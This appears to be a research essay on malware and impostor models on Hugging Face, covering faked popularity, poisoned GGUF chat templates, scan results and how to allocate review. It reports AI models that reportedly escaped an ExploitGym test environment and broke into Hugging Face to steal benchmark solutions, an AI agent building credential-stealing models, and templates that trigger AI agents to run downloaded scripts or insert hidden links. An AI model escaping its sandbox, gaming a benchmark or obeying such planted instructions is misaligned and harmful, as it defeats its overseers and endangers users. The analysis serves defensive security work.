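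Other imitations have reached far fewer people. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported another fake Qwen2 model with 108 downloads in three days. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers a fake Llama model that JFrog, a software security company, found in November. An AI agent had built it and tested it on its own machine, and the test published the agent's secret keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 related repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. The attack failed, but it suggests that imitations are becoming easy enough to make that attackers can publish them in large numbers, even if most attract nobody.

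Concentration gives impostors well-known names to copy. It also means each famous name has a known owner, so a company can search for copies of its releases, and a user can check the account name before the slash in the repository's name.

### Forging popularity

Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, which highlights models currently attracting attention. It collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered both numbers almost certainly inflated.

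The evidence of fakery is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. Some real users choose such names, but they would rarely make up almost all of a genuine audience.

Outsiders can't inspect the downloads in the same way, because the hub doesn't publish who made them. But the total of 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is still suspicious. Over a full month, that pace would have put a repository from an unknown account among the hub's 100 most downloaded. One computer could also have produced the total, because the hub counts repeated requests from the same user and the pace is fewer than four requests a second.

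In the formula, a forged download adds no victims. The forger hopes it will raise D by moving the repository up a list that real people see, and raise s by reassuring them enough to run the script. If 1% of the 244,000 downloads came from real people and a tenth of those ran the script on Windows, the attack had 244 victims. If nearly all the downloads were real, it could have had a hundred times as many. Nobody has published a count of infected machines, so the 244,000 downloads are very weak evidence of how much harm the attack did.

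An attacker can reach many users by faking a model's popularity, because a few models at the top of each list on the hub get most of the views. Users also reasonably take a high rank as a sign that others have tried the model. Ranking first would help an attacker much less if every model had a similar number of users.

The same visibility also seems to have helped expose the attack. HiddenLayer found the malicious code on May 7, while the repository was near the top of the trending list. Some of the accounts behind the likes also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code on April 24, almost two weeks earlier. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these six were found during the later analysis. They had probably escaped notice because they were less prominent, and the fake likes on privacy-filter led to their discovery.

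Some attackers use the hub as free web hosting and don't try to reach the top of any list. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake cheats for computer games. At least one of the installers contained a program that steals data from Windows machines. The campaign targeted people who may have had no interest in AI, so a defence based on the most downloaded models would have missed all of it.

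### Becoming a trusted repackager

Five of the six anthfu repositories had "GGUF" in their names, so they looked like the converted copies that many people need to run a model at home. An attacker can easily imitate a repackager, because users expect these files to come from accounts they don't know. Becoming a trusted repackager takes longer but would let an attacker reach many more users.

An attacker could take over an established repackaging account or build one over months by publishing clean copies of models. Building an account requires no break-in and lets the attacker choose when to add malicious content. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a small campaign that planted its files first and activated the poisoned template later.

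Established repackagers can reach many users for short periods. The downloads Unsloth reported for its Qwen3.8 files average 42,500 an hour over five days. If an attacker had controlled those files for two hours that week, they would have been downloaded about 85,000 times, though by fewer machines. A month later, two hours of control would probably yield far fewer downloads. The timing of an attack on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would hardly matter, because programs request it around the clock.

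The other factors could also favour the attacker. Nearly everyone who ran a file with a poisoned template would be exposed, and T could be long because honest copies also differ from the originals.

None of the attacks that HiddenLayer, Antipov, ThreatRoundup and Düzgün describe went through a large repackager. It is uncertain whether anyone has ever compromised one. An attack through altered weights or a rarely triggered template might leave few visible signs, so the lack of such a case in these reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

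The concentration of downloads makes the leading repackaging accounts valuable to steal, since each publishes many models. It also makes it harder for an attacker to build an audience with a new account, which has to compete with more than 200,000 other GGUF repositories and with names people already know. By the time the attacker's account has a large audience, it also has users who compare versions and report faults.

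### Compromising the hub

An attacker with enough control of the hub's own systems could change any repository. The 3,000 busiest alone receive about 3.9 million requests an hour, and the attacker could affect more than half of those requests by changing only the top 100 repositories.

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and moved into several other systems. The company found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its own software packages and found them clean.

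Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a group of its own AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the benchmark's solutions, which they then took from its production database. The attack did not appear to target the hub's users. But the large amount of AI material stored on the hub made it an attractive place to look, and would also attract an intruder who wanted to harm its users.

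The investigation found no unauthorised package, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that this doesn't prove the intruder lacked the access needed to publish one. Breached.company (2026) reports that later investigations rejected the first accounts of the attack, which described a single agent at work over one weekend.

TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier security incident at the hub. The company suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces, and it revoked some of the tokens among them. An attacker with stolen tokens could change popular repositories one at a time, without lasting control of the hub.

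When most models are on one hub, one break-in could affect all of them, but one security team can also stop an attack everywhere at once. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials centrally and rebuilt the compromised machines. If the same models were spread over hundreds of small sites, each break-in would affect fewer models, but many of those sites would have nobody on duty to notice one.

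### Popularity and time until removal

If defenders remove malicious files from popular repositories fast enough, the extra downloads might not help the attacker. The documented cases allow a rough check of this.

| Case | Route | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning package, 2026 | Takeover | 42 minutes |
| Bitwarden CLI package, 2026 | Takeover | 90 minutes |
| chalk, debug and 16 other npm packages, 2025 | Takeover | About 2 hours |
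| Fake Llama models, November 2026 | Impersonation | Less than a day |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | Impersonation and forged popularity | About 18 hours |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Impersonation | 3 days |
| qwen2-tiny, autumn 2026 | Impersonation | At most about 8 weeks |

The takeovers ended sooner than the impersonations, possibly because more people watch popular software. But all three takeovers involved software packages. Security companies routinely scan new package versions, and packages consist mostly of code that a person can read, unlike a model's weights, so a takeover of a popular model might last longer. The list includes only attacks that someone noticed, so the typical time online could be longer for every route.

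An attacker who takes over a very popular repository can reach many users even if a defender removes the malicious version quickly. At its July rate, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives 28,412 requests in just under five minutes, as many as the fake model qwen2-tiny received in total. To limit a malicious version to the same reach, the defender would have to detect and remove it within that time, and no takeover in the table ended that quickly.

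The chance of getting in matters more. A two-hour takeover of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would bring the malicious version about 709,000 requests. The fake Qwen2 model got about 4% as many. If the same share of requests led to victims in both cases, an attacker with less than a 4% chance of taking over the repository could expect more victims from the imitation. This assumption favors the takeover, since many of the 709,000 requests would come from the same machines. An imitation also takes few resources, and the attacker can try again the next day under another name.

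### Copying popular models instead of capturing them

The malicious models in these Hugging Face cases all came from accounts that borrowed a well-known name, not from the original developer's account. One likely reason is that an attempted takeover has little chance of success. Another is that controlling a popular model may not let an attacker run code on its users' machines. Many repositories use the safetensors format, which contains no code, and Transformers by default ignores any Python files that come with a model. An npm package, by contrast, consists of code that its users intend to run.

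The impostors mostly copied models that people were talking about or already knew by name, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several versions of Qwen. They had less reason to imitate the small, old models that lead the download ranking. An imitation works only if a person chooses it, and those models are requested by programs that use their exact names. The trending list is therefore a better guide than the download ranking to what an impostor will copy. The download ranking is still more useful for identifying which repositories would be most damaging to lose.

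So far, attackers on Hugging Face have mostly imitated the most downloaded repositories rather than taken them over. The evidence of imitation is stronger than the evidence that no takeovers have happened, because an impostor must be visible to find victims, while someone who had quietly altered the weights of a trusted model would try to stay unnoticed. The npm attack started with one convincing email to one maintainer, and the people who run popular Hugging Face accounts could be targeted the same way.

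## Where malicious repositories have been found

No known malicious model repository with a credible download count has come close to the hub's top 3,000. The highest such count, reported in Antipov's article on the cryptocurrency-mining campaign, is 28,412 downloads of qwen2-tiny over at most eight weeks. The 3,000th repository in Friedman's July ranking had 71,206 downloads in 30 days. Open-OSS/privacy-filter displayed a much higher count, but HiddenLayer considered it almost certainly inflated.

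The danger therefore seems to lie in rarely downloaded repositories. But few researchers have scanned popular repositories separately. Scan results also differ widely, from one problem model in 77 on the hub to one in 655,000, so comparing them requires knowing what each scan counted.

### GGUF files and their templates

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. The scan looked for poisoned chat templates and for programs hidden inside GGUF files. It covered 572,184 templates (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026) and 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). It did not look for malicious pickle files or Python code, so the result doesn't show how many repositories contain them.

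An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. Each contained a Windows program that steals passwords and lets an attacker control the machine. The program was stored after the end of the weights, where software that runs models never reads. The template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line. The other three, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. Their templates instructed any agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script if a user's message contained "What is".

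Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by November 27, and timdedid's three had 482 between them, for a total of 2,428. Düzgün's report calls these "2400+ Victims" in its title, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even the number of people would overstate the harm, because Mir2k added the command to the templates only on November 26. Earlier downloads contained the program but nothing to start it, and later users still had to paste the command themselves. As KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out, nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected, and the number could be zero.

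The download count kept rising after the report came out. Faisal gives a total of 2,807 as of November 28, by which time Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Some of the extra downloads may have come from researchers who wanted a sample. On November 29, KIberblick found one of timdedid's files still available on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Counts of Hugging Face downloads would not include these.

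Two earlier studies of GGUF templates disagree. For *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson collected the templates of the 156,838 GGUF models that the hub listed in January 2026. Hodgkinson read the roughly 50 that remained after duplicates were removed and found none that were malicious. Hodgkinson treated a template as concerning if it differed from the one displayed on the repository's page, especially if it added undisclosed instructions. The differences were in style or in compatibility with particular software.

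*Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 malicious templates. Twenty contained code that would run on the user's machine if a program processed the template unsafely. The other four ran no code but changed the model's answers under certain conditions. The number of models suggests that the audit took place between Hodgkinson's study and Düzgün's scan.

*Canary* reports zero false positives but describes its findings as risk indicators, not proof that a model is malicious. Its clearest example comes from a repository called test-qwen2.5-7B, whose template inserts a link and tells the model not to explain why. The name suggests that somebody was testing the method. If most of the 24 were tests like this, Düzgün may have seen them and left them out, or their owners may have deleted them by November. It is harder to explain why Hodgkinson found none, since a poisoned template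 would be unusual and should survive the removal of duplicates. Perhaps most of the 24 appeared after January.

### Models that misbehave when loaded

Other researchers load models in an isolated environment and watch what they do. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which runs each model and records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network). ModelShield distinguishes the model's calls from those of the surrounding software, and reports the model only if those calls match a known pattern of harmful behaviour.

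Ali and Case ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, along with 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and none on the other two sites. They class only two as real-world malware. One was lqc_model, a fake Qwen2 model from outside the mining campaign, which had 108 downloads. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers.

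By August 19 they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real-world malware. One of these, minilm-finetuned, was named after the family of models that leads the download ranking. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, after 126 downloads. 126 people are unlikely to have found a new repository from an unknown account that fast, so most of these requests probably came from automated systems that fetch new uploads. If so, almost all 108 downloads of lqc_model could also have come from machines that never ran it.

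*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar experiment on PyTorch and Keras models in 40,162 repositories last updated in 2025. The researchers loaded 77,974 model files, and their tool flagged 23. They inspected those files by hand and confirmed that each did something malicious, such as running system commands or opening a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

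*Models Are Codes* (2024) analysed suspicious code without running it. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, and nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets.

These rates are fairly close, ranging from one in 2,100 to one in 7,700. But most of the hits were probably not attacks. In Ali and Case's two rounds, four of the 146 malicious models were real-world malware, or one in every 82,000 models scanned.

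### "Unsafe" and "malicious"

The largest totals by far come from Protect AI, which scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the company has examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. The hub had fewer than three million models when that article appeared in May 2026, so the four million must include deleted models or several versions of the same model.

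Most scanners treat a file as unsafe if it could run code or refers to a function that attackers often use. A file is malicious if somebody built it to do something the user wouldn't want. Ali and Case ran four scanners that inspect files without running them on a subset of 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. The other 557 used the same functions for ordinary purposes. If the same proportion held for the 51,700 models Protect AI flagged, about 730 would be malicious. This estimate is rough because Protect AI may use stricter rules.

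An earlier study used "unsafe" broadly. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) examined 22,834 model files from popular repositories, 59% of which were in formats they considered unsafe. They then inserted a harmless payload into copies of 10,528 of these files and got it to run in 96% of them. This shows only that an attacker could have used the formats. For files in ONNX, a common format, the victim would also have to run a command taken from the file's description.

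Casey and colleagues searched for malicious files by tracing what 12,973 files did while loading. The tracer flagged 86, and a manual check confirmed 14 as malicious. The researchers counted as malicious any file that opened a network connection or ran a command without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 14 opened a back door to the user's machine. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!".

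The last five repositories look like tests, and such tests make up a good part of many counts of malicious repositories. nono31's *malicious-models-repo* is openly named as malicious, had no likes, and contained six files that Hugging Face's scanner marked as unsafe. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, even the standard collection of about 80 malicious models that researchers use to compare scanners includes 18 that only print a message or do something equally harmless.

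People can also mistake a test file for a harmful one. In a discussion on the hub titled *🚩 Report*, a user reported a 44-byte GGUF file as illegal content. The user apologised after the file's owner explained that it demonstrated a bug in a program that reads GGUF files, and that the page labelled it as security research.

### Thirteen repositories, two malicious models

Totals also depend on whether researchers count files, repositories or campaigns. The 352,000 issues Protect AI reported average about seven per model. In JFrog's November 2026 report on a campaign by an AI agent, there are more than six times as many repositories as malicious models.

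According to ThreatRoundup, the agent belonged to a hacking system called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On November 24 it published a fake Llama model whose Python files collected keys and other secrets from any machine that loaded it with `trust_remote_code` turned on. The code then saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic went to a site that many companies trust. The agent accidentally leaked its own keys 14 seconds after the upload.

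The same account then created nine broken repositories, apparently to find out how a certain program loads tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces. Five hours after its first attempt, it published a fake Mistral model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for that model. Two more repositories stored stolen data.

JFrog found no data from a real victim in either place the code would have sent it. The incident counts as 13 malicious repositories, two malicious models or one campaign, depending on the counting rule. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

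### The scans side by side

The table lists the scans from the highest rate of hits to the lowest.

| Scan | What it covered | What counted as a hit | Hits | One hit per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, from The Next Web | Over 4 million models | Unsafe or suspicious content | 51,700 | 77 models |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 files | Hidden commands or connections | 14 | 930 files |
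| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | Harmful behaviour when run | 105 | 2,100 models |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 new models | Harmful behaviour when run | 41 | 2,600 models |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 files | Harmful behaviour when loaded | 23 | 3,400 files |
| *Canary* | About 185,000 GGUF models | Dangerous code or instructions in a template | 24 | 7,700 models |
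| *Models Are Codes* | 705,000 models | Malicious code | 91 | 7,700 models |
| Ali and Case, both periods | 329,164 models | Real-world malware | 4 | 82,000 models |
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories | Attacks through GGUF files | 5 | 655,000 repositories |
| Hodgkinson | 156,838 GGUF models | Malicious template | 0 | – |

The highest rate is about 8,500 times the lowest nonzero rate. Differences in what counts as a hit explain a large part of this gap, and differences in the denominator explain some of the rest. Dividing Düzgün's five hits by the number of GGUF repositories instead of all repositories gives a rate of one in 45,000, not far from Ali and Case's rate for real-world malware.

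### What each scanner can see

Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is enough to read the template. This method could not have found Mir2k's program, which was at the end of files several gigabytes long. Before November 26, it would also have missed the instructions, because Mir2k uploaded both models with clean templates and changed them later. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Mir2k's more popular model has nine billion parameters, and a four-bit copy of a model that size takes about 4.5 gigabytes.

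Scanners for pickle files mostly compare the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones, and attackers can use functions that aren't on the list. The security company ReversingLabs found that Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses, also failed to scan deliberately broken pickle files properly. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, Picklescan detected 23 and the best competing scanner detected 38. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 models are the ones it detected. When Ali discovered lqc_model in March, every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet finished, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*.

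Running a model avoids the problem of unlisted functions but misses anything that doesn't happen during the test. ModelShield runs on Linux, so it can't observe an attack on Windows, and it may also miss code that waits for a certain date or input. It caught five of the eight malicious models found in the 10,000-model subset. Two of the others crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing else with it. ModelShield also caught 47 of the 84 models in the standard collection of malicious models, and missed the rest largely because many of them did nothing harmful.

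### Malicious findings and download rank

No published study seems to have applied the same scanner and the same definition of "malicious" to random samples from different parts of the download ranking. Finding out whether popular repositories are more or less likely to be malicious would require such a study.

Casey and colleagues came closest to examining the most downloaded repositories. In March 2024 they ranked 555,755 repositories by downloads and studied the top 4,023. They say that a sample of this size gives 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error, but that calculation applies only to a random sample. The top 0.7% can't represent the whole hub, because popular repositories have more experienced owners and more users who complain, and they may use different file formats. The finding that 59% of files are in unsafe formats therefore holds for popular repositories in early 2024 but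 can't be extended to the other 551,732.

If the study's 14 malicious files all came from the top 4,023 repositories, as its design suggests, then malicious files were more common among popular repositories in 2024 than in the later scans of ordinary ones. This is puzzling, but the paper doesn't give the repositories' names or download counts, and it defined "malicious" loosely. Nine of the files contained the same code with different addresses, so a few people may have made most of them. Researchers and scanners can also raise a test file's download count by examining it.

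*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines who uses 16,977 models that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged. Few have visible users. 657 appear in at least one Space, 136 have served as the base for another model, and 68 appear in source code that produces software packages. The 419 models built on flagged ones had 22,963 downloads in total. Most models on the hub have few users too, so without the same figures for unflagged models, it is impossible to say whether flagged ones are unusually obscure.

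Some models flagged as "unsafe" rank high in downloads. The one that developers build on most is YOLO11, a model for detecting objects in images, with more than 54,000 downloads and 100 derivatives. Its developer, Ultralytics, hosts it in its own account. A flag on such a repository more likely reflects an old file format than an attack. The known malicious repositories for which download counts are available rank lower.

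These malicious repositories are not at the very bottom of the download rankings, however. At least half of all models never reach 200 downloads, and Mir2k's larger model had 1,488 within five days. If downloads fall as steeply below rank 3,000 as they do just above that rank in Friedman's data, a repository with 1,488 monthly downloads would rank around 42,000th, in the top 1.5% of the hub. With 108 downloads, lqc_model would rank far lower.

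The lack of known malicious repositories in the top 3,000 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Those 3,000 are about 0.1% of the hub. The other scans in the table, excluding Protect AI's and the one by Casey and colleagues, found about 290 malicious models or files. If these were distributed at random regardless of popularity, the expected number in the top 3,000 would be 0.3, with a 75% chance of finding none. Also, half of the 290 came from Ali and Case, whose main scan covered only models uploaded in a six-week period, so it could not have found a malicious change to a popular repository from 2021.

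### 2,428 downloads in half a minute

From January to July 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads, an average of about 85 a second. Düzgün counted 2,428 requests for all five malicious GGUF models combined. At its average rate, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives that many in 29 seconds.

An attacker who controlled that one repository for less than a minute could therefore receive more requests than both of those campaigns did in their first week. This is why a takeover of a popular repository matters even if it hardly ever happens. A count of malicious repositories would give it the same weight as a test that prints "pwnd!".

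The 2,428 requests are not a count of infected machines. Many requests come from the same few machines. Many others only check whether a saved copy is current, and normally download nothing new. After a malicious change, though, such a check would lead a program that follows the latest version to download the malicious version.

The conclusion holds even if only one request in a thousand led a new machine to fetch the malicious version. The attacker would then need about eight hours to reach 2,428 machines, which is still less time than Mir2k's and timdedid's models were online. The comparison doesn't measure how likely a takeover is, and none of these scans found one.

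### Attacks that nobody has detected

Every hit in the table is an attack or test that somebody noticed, so the table reflects what scanners are good at finding as much as what attackers do. Reverse shells appear often, partly because they are easy to recognise. The scans that run models check for contact with the operating system, not for wrong answers, and *Canary* never examines the weights. If someone had trained a popular model to write insecure code for one company, neither method would have found it.

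Scans can also miss attacks that are removed quickly. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on the hub, but it missed the fake models that the ARTEX agent had published two days earlier, because Hugging Face had already disabled them. Similarly, if an attacker changed a popular repository for an hour and then restored the original files, a scan the next day would find a clean repository. The malicious version would normally remain in the repository's Git history, unless the attacker had erased it, but someone would have to look there.

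## Where to put scanning and review

In early 2026 Hugging Face gained about 76,000 model repositories a month. Spending one hour on each would occupy about 475 full-time reviewers, who would have to review a repository again whenever its owner changed a file. A program can check many files in less than a second, so a hub can scan everything automatically, whether or not anyone downloads it. Download concentration matters mainly for slower work, such as reading suspicious code, testing whether somebody has altered a model's weights, or repeating a conversion to check a quantized copy.

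### What Hugging Face scans now

The broadest check is an antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program, on repository files at every commit. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect dangerous code in model formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`, and says this takes milliseconds. Hugging Face also lists a scanner for pickle files and one for secrets, such as access keys left in a file by mistake.

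Three outside companies add their own scan results. Protect AI traces what the code in PyTorch and pickle files would do (*4M Models Scanned*). JFrog does something similar because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog gives the example of a harmless test file, with a name beginning "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN", that earlier scanners on the hub had marked as unsafe.

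Hugging Face began working with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, in October 2025. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025) explains that the hub looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database without sending the file itself. The result then appears beside the file on the hub (VirusTotal, 2025). A lookup can't identify a malicious file that nobody has submitted before, and an attacker can get a new hash by changing one byte. Hugging Face has sent the files themselves at least once, when it uploaded all those from a group of repositories connected with the July 2026 intrusion, according to HiddenLayer.

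| Scanner | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Files at every commit | Can't scan files over two gigabytes |
| Pickle scanner | Functions that a pickle file calls | Misses functions that aren't on its list |
| Secrets scanner | Access keys left in files | Doesn't look for attacks |
| Protect AI | Code in model files | Doesn't test how a model answers |
| JFrog | Code in model files | Doesn't test how a model answers |
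| VirusTotal | File hashes | Knows only files that someone has submitted |

The size limit comes from ClamAV itself, as a user noted in the forum thread *ClamAV*. The scanners can also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product doesn't, or vice versa.

When ClamAV flags a file, a warning appears on the repository's page, and removing the file is up to the owner. The warning helps people who read the page, but most requests to the most downloaded repositories come from programs that don't read it. Some companies sell stronger protection. Protect AI's Guardian product automatically blocks threats for its customers, and Cisco's customers can block risky models on their own networks.

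A ClamAV scan can also take a few minutes. At its July rate, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives about 18,000 requests in three minutes. For a repository like that, the hub could keep serving the previous version until every scanner had finished with the new one. This would delay the owner's updates by a few minutes, and the model is rarely updated.

### Cheap checks that could cover every repository

In November, Düzgün scanned every public model repository, so one researcher can check the whole hub for at least some kinds of attack. Faisal reports that the hub's GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes. Downloading all of that at ten gigabits a second would take 24 days. Reading the first 20 megabytes of one file in each repository, enough to get the chat template, would take about an hour.

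The same small download can reveal a program hidden after the weights. A scanner can calculate from the file's list of tensors where the last one ends, and compare the result with the file's size. The account Mir2k had tried to defeat other methods. Düzgün found half a megabyte of filler after the program in one of its files, which would fool a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes. The program in the other file was compressed and had no recognisable signature. Neither trick affects the size comparison. Safetensors files don't have this problem, because the loader rejects any file that its listed tensors don't fill exactly.

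Düzgün has published a tool, gguf-radar, that checks for suspicious templates and surplus bytes without running anything. KIberblick had not tested it and recommends reading its code before using it, since it was two days old. Neither check would find data hidden in the weights, a method researchers demonstrated in 2021.

People could read every distinct chat template on the hub. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models, with about 2,600 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one person could read those in about 54 working days and then only need to read new ones. The initial job may be much smaller, because Hodgkinson's study for Splunk had only about 50 templates left after removing duplicates. Popularity hardly matters here, because a template that appears in 10,000 repositories takes no longer to read than one that appears once.

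Every check has to run again after each commit, since Mir2k uploaded clean templates and replaced them days later. Even repeated checks can miss changes made outside the repository. HiddenLayer describes how the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its commands from a public website for storing text, which let the attacker change the malware without touching the repository. A scanner can flag the script for fetching and running remote commands, but it can't check commands the attacker adds later.

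### Checks that take hours

Protect AI's automatic scans had flagged 51,700 models by May 2026, according to The Next Web. One person spending 15 minutes on each would need more than six years for a first look at them all. Most would turn out to be harmless, so reviewers need a way to decide which to open first.

Testing for altered weights takes even more effort, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to misbehave only when a question mentions a certain company, and one question in 100,000 mentions it. A test with 10,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of including at least one such question. The tester would also have to notice that the answer was wrong. Comparing the model with an earlier version helps if a trustworthy one exists.

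Repeating a conversion gives a clearer result, but only for one file at a time, and a GGUF repository may contain a dozen.

Testing or converting strangers' models is dangerous for the hub, because the files may be built to attack whoever opens them. Hugging Face found that the malicious dataset behind the July intrusion ran its code through a loading script and a template in a configuration file. A hub should do this work on isolated machines that hold no useful credentials.

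### Dividing a fixed amount of review

Suppose repository i has dᵢ downloads a month and a chance pᵢ of containing something malicious. Without review, the expected number of malicious downloads is dᵢ × pᵢ. If reviewers spend xᵢ days on it, some chance remains that they miss the problem. A simple assumption is that this chance falls by the same proportion with every further day, which gives a total remaining loss of

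`loss = Σ dᵢ × pᵢ × exp(−xᵢ / c)`

Here c is the review time that cuts the remaining loss to about 37% of what it was. It is different from the c in the formula for expected victims, which was an attacker's chance of getting in. Military planners used the same assumption in the 1940s to decide where to search for submarines.

Another hour on repository i saves an amount proportional to

`(dᵢ × pᵢ / c) × exp(−xᵢ / c)`

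In the best split, the last hour must save the same amount on every repository that gets any review. If it saved more on one than on another, moving an hour between them would reduce the loss. Setting the savings equal and solving for xᵢ gives

`xᵢ = c × ln(dᵢ × pᵢ / t)`

where t is a cut-off that depends on the budget. Any repository with dᵢ × pᵢ below t gets no review at all. Above the cut-off, review time grows only with the logarithm, so a repository with ten times the expected loss gets 2.3c more days, not ten times as many.

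In an example with three repositories, A, B and C have expected losses of 100, 10 and 1, c is one day and the budget is four days. If only A and B get review, then ln(100/t) + ln(10/t) = 4, so t² = 1,000/e⁴ and the cut-off t is 4.28. C's expected loss is below that, as assumed. A gets 3.15 days of review and B gets 0.85.

| Days on A, B and C | Left on A | Left on B | Left on C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
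| 3.15, 0.85, 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 1.33 each | 26.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 29.3 |

Spending all the review time on A is much better than splitting it equally, but it still wastes effort, because the fourth day on A prevents only about three malicious downloads and the first day on B would prevent more than six. C would get review time only if the total rose above 6.9 days.

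The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much concentration helps. Suppose there are 3,000 repositories whose downloads are inversely proportional to rank, all with the same chance of compromise, and 100 days of review with c still at one day. The best plan reviews about 103 repositories. The top one gets 4.6 days, the tenth 2.3 days and the fiftieth about 17 hours, where a day is 24 hours of work by a team in shifts. The 100 days of review cut the expected loss by about 49%, compared with 3% if all 3,000 repositories had equal downloads. The real figure would be somewhat below 49%, since the 1/rank law overstates the top 100's share in July 2026 by seven percentage points.

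Nobody knows pᵢ with any precision, but review time depends on its logarithm, which reduces the effect of errors. If a team overestimates one repository's risk by a factor of two, it spends about 0.7c too long there. Errors matter most near the cut-off, where an underestimate can leave a repository with no review.

The assumption about what review can find matters more. If 40% of malicious changes are hidden so well that no amount of review would reveal them, the best split of the four days stays the same, but the remaining loss rises from 9.6 to about 50. Better tests for altered weights could therefore reduce the loss more than a better ranking of which models to test.

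### If attackers respond to the defence

By reviewing popular repositories first, a team can cover most downloads with a short list. According to Friedman, the top 100 repositories had 53.4% of downloads in the July sample. Many models near the top are also easy to guard. Nine of the top ten were not text generators, and most of those nine were compact models for comparing, ranking or classifying text. A team can review an old model of this kind once, record its file hashes and raise an alarm if the hash of a weights file ever changes.

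The formula treats each repository's risk as fixed, but attackers can look for repositories that defenders have left unprotected. Economists and computer scientists study this as a security game, in which the defender first divides protection among the repositories, and the attacker then sees the division and picks the target with the largest expected gain. In this version, p is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and the defender tries to limit the expected harm from the worst target instead of the total.

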